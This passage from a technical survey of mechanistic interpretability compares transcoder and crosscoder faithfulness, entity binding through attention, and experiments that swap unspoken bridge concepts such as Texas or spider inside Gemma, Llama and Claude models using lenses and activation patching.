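The graphs from the two kinds of transcoder differ most clearly on the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma-2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of late features promotes forms of the word "sell", and another promotes present-tense verbs. Together they single out "sell", so the model seems to use general grammar along with some memorisation. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the verb features. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

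Lange and colleagues tested the verb features on text unrelated to the licence. The features activated at the expected places in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them on the licence changed the prediction to "selling", and doing the same on an invented licence also produced "-ing" forms. These results are good evidence that the features correspond to something Gemma uses. They don't settle which graph is correct for the memorised text, and Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the extra structure might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoder.

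Ameisen and colleagues had already found a possible case involving countries and capitals. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. Part of the difference arose because the CLT merged repeated Copenhagen features. But in the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforced each other through later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this reinforcement. They write that if it happens in the model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

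#### Changing the penalty

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to N layers counts as N instead of √N, but they had not tested this. One researcher who tried something similar on Qwen 3 reported informally that it made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. The tanh function may explain this. In the example above, the penalty for one feature that writes to four layers would rise only from 0.96 to tanh(4), or 0.999, while the total penalty for four separate features would still be 3.05.

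Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a CLT needs 3,240 sets of output weights, one for each pair of layers it can connect. A limit of five layers per feature would reduce this to about 400, so training would also take much less compute. However, features could still skip steps within those five layers.

### A memorised example that the model never memorised

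Transcoders can be unfaithful even when there is only one layer to imitate. Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, showed this with a network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random, mostly zero inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each position in the list. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises p as a whole and outputs p, although the network treats p like any other input. The transcoder then needs only one active feature for p instead of three. More repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty made such features more likely.

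The feature gives the right output for p but responds incorrectly when p changes slightly. Suppose it activates with strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), which is 1 on p. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first three outputs become 0.9, 1 and 1, while the transcoder's become 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

Olah's proposed remedy is to penalise this difference during training. The added penalty compares the Jacobians (matrices of derivatives) of the real layer and the transcoder:

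‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

Computing it in full would take a lot of compute, so Olah estimates it by comparing how the two respond to changes in random directions. In this example, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

The same idea might discourage a CLT from skipping steps. In the hand-built network, i responds to small changes in e when both pairs differ, but a CLT with no active second-layer features doesn't reproduce this response. Olah tested the method only on the absolute-value problem and describes the work as preliminary. A transcoder could also merely imitate the right derivatives by using barely active features with large weights. In a real model, a perfect match would be undesirable because superposition adds small, irrelevant responses to the Jacobian.

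### What interventions can catch

Ameisen and colleagues warn that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) uses the same mechanisms as the model. They defend their method mainly by checking the graphs through changes to features in the original model.

The protection this gives depends on the intervention. As in the Dallas tests, researchers usually hold the model at altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects match the graph almost automatically. If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, suppressing A tests the graph only through the later effects on C and the word.

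Even those effects can fail to reveal a skipped step. Suppose a researcher suppresses the lookup feature that is active for the current inputs in the hand-built network. Suppressing its output to both layers removes e, h and i by construction. Suppressing only its output to the first layer removes e and h, and the real second layer then stops producing i. The answer changes either way, so the lookup feature seems to pass the test. To discover the missing step, the researcher would have to erase e and h while leaving the original inputs unchanged, but neither value has its own feature in the CLT's graph.

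Interventions are therefore better at exposing a false middle step than at revealing a missing one. When researchers replaced Texas with California in Haiku, they tested a step that was already in the graph. If a prompt's graph has no middle step, they have nothing to replace. They can still test for one by swapping activations taken directly from the model, without a transcoder.

Broader tests by Ameisen and colleagues gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. The researchers also made the same changes in the model and in its corrected imitation. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of reasoning are therefore the hardest to verify.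 Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar problems, so switching to them would not solve this.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. They recommend disturbing particular paths and checking the intermediate quantities that should change. Lange and colleagues propose a test of this kind, which blocks what one layer passes to a later one. The behaviour should survive if both layers are only strengthening the same feature, but fail if the second layer transforms the first layer's output.

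An intervention can work as expected without confirming the proposed mechanism, as one replication attempt shows. Anthropic had reported that Claude chooses a possible rhyme before starting a line of poetry, using features active at the preceding line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reproduces the same pattern of intervention results in open models, but finds no features for the planned word at the line break. The original mechanism might exist only in larger models, or it might exist in the smaller ones in a form that these methods missed.

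### Following one concept through the layers

A CLT feature reads at only one layer, so it can't confirm that the model still represents the same concept later. A crosscoder is a related tool that reads many layers together. It combines their activations x₁ to x_L into one sparse list of features z, then uses that list to reconstruct every layer:

z = sparse(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_Lx_L)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz

The matrices E and D determine what the features read and write. The formulas leave out constant terms. Ideally, one Texas feature would represent Texas wherever it appeared in the network.

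Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found that most crosscoder features don't combine information from many layers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four small models and gave each feature a coherence score:

coherence = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₈) ÷ (largest s)

The score is 8 if all the layers count equally and 1 if only one counts. For writing, s is the length of the vector that the feature writes to each layer. For reading, s is the relative change in the feature's activation when the researchers replace that layer's input with zeros. In Pythia-410M, the average score was above 7 for writing but only about 2 for reading.

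For example, if hiding layer 5 changes a feature's activation by 80% and hiding each of the other seven layers changes it by 10%, the feature's score is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1) ÷ 0.8, or about 1.9. Such a feature can write equally strongly to all eight layers while relying mainly on layer 5 to detect the concept.

Demou and colleagues give two reasons. Each layer has its own weights, and nothing ties a feature's weights at one layer to its weights at another. The training objective also does not depend on which layers a feature relies on. To fix the first problem, their version builds the weights for all layers from a shared set of patterns. To fix the second, it hides each layer's input 5% of the time during training but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct every layer. Sharing patterns alone did not raise the reading score, but the two changes together roughly doubled it.

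They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each of the 16,384 features in a crosscoder responded to a shared meaning or to a surface pattern, such as digits or punctuation. The table shows how many features it judged to respond to a shared meaning.

| Model | Standard crosscoder | With both changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,045 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 |
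| Gemma-2 2B | 405 | 3,319 |

The increase is large, although Demou and colleagues caution that this judge is not always reliable. The number of surface features also rose in every model except Gemma.

The higher coherence score is less impressive because the new training hides layers, and the score measures how well features work when a layer is hidden. Reading from more layers also did not make the features better at classifying text. The version with shared patterns that was trained without hiding layers classified text better in all four models. In Gemma, for example, it scored 82 out of 100, against 73.

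A low reading score also doesn't show that a concept disappears in later layers. The residual stream carries information forward, so a crosscoder may need to read Texas at only one layer to detect its presence at the next few. Even a high score doesn't show that later layers use the concept.

Some of the features that read from many layers would also be too broad to trace the Dallas question. One feature in Gemma, which scored 6.9 out of 8, responds to US states and cities, including both Philadelphia and Pennsylvania. A feature like this could be active for both Dallas and Texas, so it couldn't show when the model moves from one to the other.

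## How attention picks the right entity for each relation

"Ann's mother's employer" and "Ann's employer's mother" contain the same concepts but refer to different people. Suppose Ann's mother is Beth, who works for Carl, and Ann works for Dave, whose mother is Eve. The first phrase refers to Carl and the second to Eve. If the only active features are "Ann", "mother" and "employer", the list of features is the same for both phrases. Adding the features' vectors doesn't distinguish them either, because order doesn't affect a sum. A model could have a separate feature for "mother's employer", but it would need another one for every pair of relations. The model's activations therefore probably carry the order of the relations, or the role of each entity, in some other way.

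Researchers know most about how attention picks the right entity for each relation when the facts are in the prompt. Each fact then has its own position in the text, and attention can select the one needed to answer the question.

### The query-key rule

An attention head turns the residual stream at each position into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much to copy from position i, it compares the query at the current position with the key at position i. The weight on position i is

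αᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where q is the query, kᵢ is the key, d is the number of dimensions in each, and the sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. If only two positions are available and their scores (q · k / √d) are 4 and 1, their weights are about 0.95 and 0.05. Raising one score lowers the weights of all the other positions.

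Many models also adjust the attention scores for the distance between two positions. Otherwise, order and role can affect where a head attends only if the query and keys contain information about them.

### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt found such information in the form of binding IDs, the matching markers that pair a person with a country. Their experiments on LLaMA-30B suggest that the model simply adds the marker to the entity:

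state of the country in pair n = f(country) + b(n)

Here f depends only on the country and b only on the pair. The markers don't depend on the words' current positions. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, the model's answers hardly changed.

They also replaced the second pair's markers with various combinations of markers. When the new markers were close to the first pair's, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two people, but the model could tell the pairs apart again when the new markers were further away. Markers from other tasks also worked. On a version with three people, where chance is 33%, accuracy was 88% with the task's own markers, 80% with markers from a task about food and 71% with markers from one about coloured shapes.

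One of their experiments combines facts from the prompt with a stored fact. In the prompt, Elizabeth lives in the capital of France and Ryan lives in the capital of Scotland. The person living in Paris likes tan, and the person living in Edinburgh likes rust. The question is which colour Elizabeth likes. The model has to get from Elizabeth to France using the prompt, from France to Paris using its weights, and from Paris to tan using the prompt again.

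| Markers swapped | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Countries | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| People | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.77 |

These results are for LLaMA-65B. The link between Elizabeth and France affects the whole chain, including the step that uses a stored fact. The experiment doesn't show how the model, after recalling Paris, connects it to the next step.

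Models don't use binding IDs for every task. In a multiple-choice task, a 13-billion-parameter model seemed to store each option's label together with its text, without a separate marker.

### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how a model uses a question to find the right fact. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one character believes a container holds. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second.

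They found a repeated pattern that they call a lookback. The model copies an ordering ID to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to some other information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload forward. To answer a question, the model does this twice:

1. At the last token, pointers to the character and the container match addresses at the drink's position. The payload is the drink's ordering ID, such as "second drink".
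2. This ID becomes a new pointer, which retrieves the drink itself, such as "coffee".

To test this in Llama 3 70B, they used pairs of stories. In one story, beer comes first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. In the other, tea comes first and is the right answer. They copied the state of the last token from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time.

| Layer | New answer | What the copied state seems to contain |
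| --- | --- | --- |
| 34 to 52 | beer | a pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | tea | the drink itself |

The model answers "beer", which is wrong for both stories, because the copied state points to the first drink, and in this story that is beer. Prakash and colleagues found this effect consistently across 80 pairs of stories, although they included only stories the model had answered correctly.

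The two lookbacks are a simple case of cross-layer binding, because the result of the first determines what the second retrieves. But that result refers to a place in the prompt, and in the Dallas question there is no such place to refer to because Texas doesn't appear in the prompt.

### Three ways to find the same entity

Ordering IDs work well with two or three facts but become unreliable in longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* identifies three kinds of information that models use to retrieve an entity:

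- Positional information says where the relevant fact is in the list.
- Lexical information is the name in the question, which leads to whatever the prompt pairs with that name.
- Reflexive information points directly to the answer's own token.

The reflexive kind is necessary because a word can attend only to itself and earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model can't copy "tea" back to "Tim". When the question is "Who loves tea?", a search for "tea" therefore can't match anything stored at "Tim". An earlier step has to find a pointer to Tim.

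To separate the three, the researchers designed pairs of prompts in which each kind of information leads to a different answer. In the first prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the last token's state from the second prompt into the first.

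| What the copied state contains | Predicted answer |
| --- | --- |
| "The second fact" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that matters | tea |

For facts in the middle of a list of 20, position alone accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers, and many others came from neighbouring facts. Lexical and reflexive information made up for some of this imprecision. Reflexive information mattered more when the answer came first in its sentence, and lexical information mattered more when the answer came last.

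The researchers then fitted a formula that adds the three contributions, with a wide peak for position and sharp peaks for the other two. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all the answers as equally likely.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found two of these kinds of information in the queries and keys themselves. Their prompts put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. To isolate the part of the query-key match that depends on order, they calculated

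ΔC = average of q kᵀ when the orders match − average of q kᵀ when they differ

Anything unrelated to order should cancel out, leaving the directions that heads use to compare positions in the list. A similar subtraction was used for names. In Llama 3.1 8B, order usually took up two or three dimensions and names took up nine or ten.

They then swapped only the parts in these dimensions between the keys of the right box and a wrong one. Swapping either the order parts or the name parts moved some of the attention to the wrong box. Swapping both moved most of it, while swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. Order and name still didn't account for the whole attention score. The method also can't discover an unknown kind of information, because researchers have to specify what to compare.

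### Order and role in the question

A list of foods or boxes has only one relation, so it is a limited test of whether a model distinguishes roles. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, comes closer to the problem of distinguishing Ann's mother from Ann's employer.

Zhou measured how the model's state at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from one fact to another, such as from what Alice eats to what Bob eats. Zhou averaged this change over many lists and added the average to the state for a question about a new list of four facts. If the change was from the first fact to the second, the model should now answer with the second fact of the new list. Qwen2.5-7B gave the intended answer in 84% of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36%. Random changes of the same size almost never produced the intended answer.

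The change depends on the order of the facts, not of the names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions about someone like Carol, the state was closer to the usual state for the second fact in at least 96% of cases in all three models. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving words around afterwards has little effect. The model seems to number the facts as it reads them and can then use the numbers without counting again.

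To study roles, Zhou used sentences such as "Alice loves Bob. Carol loves David." A question can ask whom Alice loves or who loves Bob, so it has to specify both a fact and a role. In the three models, the combination of fact and role explained 65% to 82% of the variation between question states, while the person named in the question explained none. Adding the average change from one role to the other produced the intended person in 52% of cases in Qwen, 65% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. Changes that switched between facts worked about as well when Zhou measured them on other relations, such as "trusts" and "helps". The models therefore seem to represent "second fact" in a way that doesn't depend on what the fact is about.

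Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, looked at texts in which each entity has several relations. They could read the number of the entity and the number of the relation from a small set of directions in Llama 3 8B, with near-perfect accuracy. This is like the row and column of a table:

| | Mother | Employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
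| Ann | Beth | Dave |
| Beth | | Carl |
| Dave | Eve | |

To find Ann's mother's employer, a model could look up her mother, Beth, in Ann's row and then Beth's employer, Carl, in Beth's row. To find Ann's employer's mother, it could look up Ann's employer, Dave, and then his mother, Eve. Both phrases use the same two columns, so the model has to use them in the right order. Zhou's experiments test only a single lookup and leave multi-step reasoning for later work.

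### From guessing to following a chain

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to do two lookups in a row. Every prompt contained five two-hop chains, mixed together, and ended with the first entity of one chain. The model had to give that chain's last entity. The researchers shuffled the entities for each prompt, so the model couldn't memorise the facts.

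For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to choose one of the five endings at random. After about 800 steps, its accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The early model could recognise an ending without knowing which chain it belonged to. Suppose the prompt says Dallas → Texas, Texas → Austin, Oakland → California and California → Sacramento. The model added support for each entity on the right of an arrow and subtracted support for each entity on the left. With made-up numbers, this gives:

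| Entity | From the right of an arrow | From the left of an arrow | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Austin | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| California | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sacramento | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The bridges cancel out, and the two capitals tie. The later model, asked about Dallas, broke the tie as follows:

1. In the first layer, the right-hand entity of each fact copies the left-hand one, so the position of "Texas" also contains Dallas.
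2. In the second layer, the last position attends to the one that contains a copy of Dallas, and copies Texas from it.
3. In the third layer, the last position uses Texas as its new query, attends to the position that contains a copy of Texas, and copies Austin.

The MLP blocks were unnecessary. Skipping all of them left the accuracy nearly the same.

This method takes one layer per hop plus one for the initial copying, or k + 1 layers for k hops. The faster scheme that Sanford and colleagues described needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2. Guo and colleagues note that their model learned the slower method, but for two hops both methods need three layers. For eight hops, the slower method needs nine layers and the faster one needs five.

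Large models can have the same difficulty. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B could follow a single chain in the prompt but guessed when the prompt contained a second one. A small amount of fine-tuning fixed this. Newer models did much better in Greenblatt's tests with tables of facts in the prompt.

### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs leave out this kind of selection because they hold attention patterns fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to fill part of the gap. They use sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that describe an activation as a sum of a few features. Suppose the current position has features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and an earlier position has features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. A head's score for that earlier position is then

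score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + terms for bias and error

where W combines the head's query and key weights. Each term in the sum shows how much one pair of features contributed to the score. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

In one example, the prompt describes happy visits to an Aunt Sally and then breaks off in its second sentence, just after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a direct link from the first "Sally" to the answer but did not explain why the model attended to that word. The new method shows that the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally" made Haiku give generic names for an aunt.

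If the prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", two matches lead the model to predict "Sue". A "Mary" feature matches a "word after Mary" feature, and features for the names of aunts and uncles match each other. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contribute little. A head can therefore check two conditions at once without confusing them, which is useful for binding.

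The researchers also asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads responded when the stated colour matched the banana, and others when it didn't. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries changed the answer from yes to no. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of that. It seems that a model can check a fact without first retrieving the right answer. True-or-false questions about multi-hop statements are therefore weaker tests of whether a model finds the bridge entity than questions asking for the final answer.

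The method explains a head's score for one position at a time. Because positions compete for attention, researchers may also need to know why other positions scored low, which they still have to investigate by hand. The links that pass through MLPs are also less reliable than in the original graphs, because they may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as a subject for future work, so they haven't yet shown how Haiku would keep Texas and California apart in a prompt about both.

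### One behaviour, many heads

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, the researchers had to change 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many, so some heads had apparently been compensating for others.

A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads from the start, which researchers call attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network to imitate an attention layer using features that could each draw on several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to imitate the layer equally well. Features also seemed to be spread over layers, since describing layers 4 and 10 of an 18-layer model together took roughly half as many active features as describing them separately. They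 present these results as preliminary.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect in *HeadVis* that some attention features are spread over several heads. They report no confirmed case in a real language model, and nobody at Anthropic had found a clear example by May 2026. A convincing example would be a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when researchers look at several heads together.

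A single head in Haiku has three unrelated functions. It links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. Calling a head a "binding head" based on one task is therefore risky. Removing that head could damage other abilities, and the binding might survive because other heads take over.

### When the facts are in the weights

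Attention can use facts stored in the model even when the prompt doesn't state them. Another head that Luger and colleagues studied picks out the item that doesn't belong in a list. They wrote 185 sentences stating that five cities were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The sentences don't identify the foreign city, so the head must rely on stored knowledge.

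In a text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended strongly from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the unrelated word "a". The researchers traced this partly to Zambia features at "a", which another head had copied from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Attention can therefore select a position because of something the model has recalled, even if the word at that position is unrelated. A later head could find a bridge entity the same way if the model had recalled it at an earlier position.

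Whether a model can apply each relation to the right entity depends partly on word order. Prince William's wife's father is Michael Middleton, while William's father's wife is Camilla. The phrase "Prince William's wife's father" gives the relations in the order the model must use them. The model can recall Catherine at "wife", and attention can then carry her identity to "father". The small transformers that Zhang and colleagues trained on invented facts seem to work this way. The questions they were given use the same order, and the models depend on attention from the second relation to the first.

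"The father of the wife of Prince William" is harder. Attention can't look ahead, so the states at "father" and "wife" contain nothing about William. Both lookups have to happen at his name or later. If both happen at the same position, the residual stream there might contain William, Catherine, "wife" and "father", and attention would have no separate positions to choose between. Earlier layers would have to apply "wife" to William, and later ones "father" to Catherine. The Dallas prompt has the same form, since "capital" comes before "state" and "Dallas" comes last. Binding IDs might help by marking which relation to apply first, but the experiments with facts in the prompt don't test this.

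Small models can at least learn to tell the two orders apart when the facts are in their weights. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, 20 of the 400 possible two-hop questions about each person use the same relation twice, and the other 380 form 190 pairs that differ only in order. If the two orders lead to different people, as they nearly always do with random facts, a model that ignores order can get only one question in each pair right. Its accuracy could be at most

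(20 + 190) ÷ 400 = 52.5%

With enough training, the models got at least 80% of new questions right, so they must have used the order. Their accuracy doesn't show how they represented that order.

An experiment like the one with beer and tea could look for that representation in large models by copying the last token's state from a question about one man's father's wife into a question about another man's wife's father. If the relations reach the last token before the subject does, as Geva and colleagues' results on single facts suggest, a state copied at the right layer might contain the order of the relations but not yet the first man's identity. If the model then named the second man's father's wife, who is the answer to neither question, the order would have transferred without the first man's identity.

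## Swapping the unspoken middle step in Claude models

When Anthropic's researchers replaced Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. That experiment used a single prompt about capitals and relied on an imperfect transcoder. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, also at Anthropic, swapped the bridge entity in dozens of two-hop prompts in newer Claude models without using a transcoder. They also tested whether a model can use one representation of a country to answer questions about its capital, language and continent. They use "workspace" to mean a small set of representations that many parts of the network can write to and read from.

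### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers, where a concept may lie along a different direction from the one it has in the last layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to an activation. For each layer, the researchers:

1. run the model on a passage and calculate how a tiny change in that layer's residual stream, at one position, would change the last layer's stream at the same position and at every later one (the Jacobian);
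2. average the Jacobians over the positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each;
3. multiply the activation they want to read by this average matrix, and convert the result to vocabulary scores in the usual way.

In symbols,

Jₗ = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over all passages and all positions t′ ≥ t

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

where hₗ is the activation at layer l, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, W is the matrix that gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting Jₗ to the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

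Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, and the last layer reads "the" from the first and "Texas" from the second. A middle layer represents Texas as (1, 0), so the logit lens shows "the". If later layers usually move most of the first coordinate into the second, the average Jacobian might be

J = [0.1 0; 0.9 1]

with a semicolon between its two rows. Then J(1, 0) = (0.1, 0.9), and the J-lens shows "Texas".

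The average has to cover many unrelated passages. On the Dallas prompt alone, a push towards Texas would probably make "Austin" more likely, because completing the prompt requires the capital of Texas. Across ordinary text, the same push mostly makes the word "Texas" more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Hernandez and colleagues also averaged Jacobians, but over eight examples of one relation, so each of their maps worked only for that relation.

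Gurnee and colleagues compared three tools on a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unstated bridge is Mars. They number layers from 0 to 100, so layer 58 is 58% of the way through the network.

| Tool | Top word, from earlier to later layers |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | meaningless fragments below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onwards |

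The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer as soon as the activation contains any information that points to it. A researcher using only the tuned lens might conclude that the answer came before the bridge, as in layer-order inversion. The J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage.

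The J-lens was only modestly better than the logit lens at reading bridges on two-hop prompts. But removing a bridge's J-lens direction from the activations disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens direction for the same word.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), a community article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, but the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The comparison involved no intervention on Gemma's activations, so it supports the J-lens as a way of reading bridges but doesn't test whether Gemma uses them.

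### From spider to ant

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector, the direction that on average makes the model more likely to say that token. To exchange two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues work out how much of each vector the activation contains and swap the two amounts:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two J-lens vectors, V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the two amounts, and h′ is the new activation.

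For example, let the spider vector be (1, 0, 0) and the ant vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3.3, 0.4, 2) is 3 × spider + 0.5 × ant + (0, 0, 2). Swapping the 3 and the 0.5 gives (2.3, 2.4, 2). The third coordinate, which stands for everything else in the activation, stays the same. The pseudoinverse matters because the two vectors are not orthogonal. The activation's dot product with the ant vector alone is 2.3, although the activation contains only 0.5 of that vector.

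On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced spider with ant at every position, the top answer changed to 6, even though the prompt still mentioned webs. Neither "spider" nor "ant" appeared in the text.

The earlier experiment on the Dallas prompt pushed features to between two and eight times their normal strength. A swap only exchanges amounts already in the activation, so it probably stays closer to the model's normal behaviour.

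The bridge can be in a different language from the answer. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model outputs the Chinese word for "big", while the J-lens also shows the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

### How often the swap works

Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 two-hop prompts, replacing each bridge with a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as successful only if the new bridge's answer became the model's top answer. This happened in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are good evidence that the bridge can control the answer on many prompts, not only the Dallas one.

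The swap results don't show how often the models normally use the bridge. A failed swap could mean that the model used a shortcut, or that it represented the bridge along a different direction from the J-lens vector. A successful swap doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a strong signal for "ant" might override a memorised link from webs to eight.

The experiment may also be flawed, because the J-lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of the one for "6". The swap would then change the answer directly, without any second hop.

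To check whether the bridge swap worked only through a hidden answer, the researchers compared swapping bridges with swapping answers at different depths. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the bridge swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which is consistent with the model using the bridge before it has computed the answer.

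The comparison is also stronger evidence about order than the layer at which a word first becomes readable, because it shows when each representation affects the output. But it covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, and the model is most likely to have used the bridge in those trials.

### The part of the bridge that matters

A J-lens vector might be only one of several representations of the bridge that could change the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues built another without the lens. For each bridge, they averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average across all bridges.

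The researchers split the result into a verbalizable part and a remainder. The verbalizable part is the best approximation they could make from a sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights. It typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. They swapped each part separately on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What they swapped | Answers that changed to match the new bridge |
| --- | --- |
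| J-lens vectors for the two bridges | 60% |
| Verbalizable part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalizable part held at its original value | 6% |

The small verbalizable part had more than twice the effect of the remainder. The last row tests how the remainder has its effect. Later layers might, for instance, detect France in the remainder and write it back into the verbalizable part. When that part was held fixed to block this route, most of the remainder's effect disappeared.

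The 6% figure may understate what the remainder can do alone. If the original bridge is China, holding the verbalizable part fixed keeps a normal-strength signal for China in the model, which competes with a remainder that points to France. The result shows that the verbalizable part usually prevails when the two conflict, but not that the remainder can't support a second hop.

### Two middle steps in arithmetic

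Gurnee and colleagues also followed a calculation with two unstated intermediate results. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, the J-lens scores for 21, 42 and 49 rise together at first. Then 21 reaches the top at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the final layers.

The researchers checked this order with a form of activation patching. To replace 21 with another number, they took the average activation from prompts in which the first result was that number, subtracted the average from prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at one layer. If the replacement is 30, the answer should become 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. Changing the first result at around layer 71 altered the answer, but changing it much earlier or later had no effect. Changing the second result worked at around layer 79, and changing the final answer worked only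 in the last few layers.

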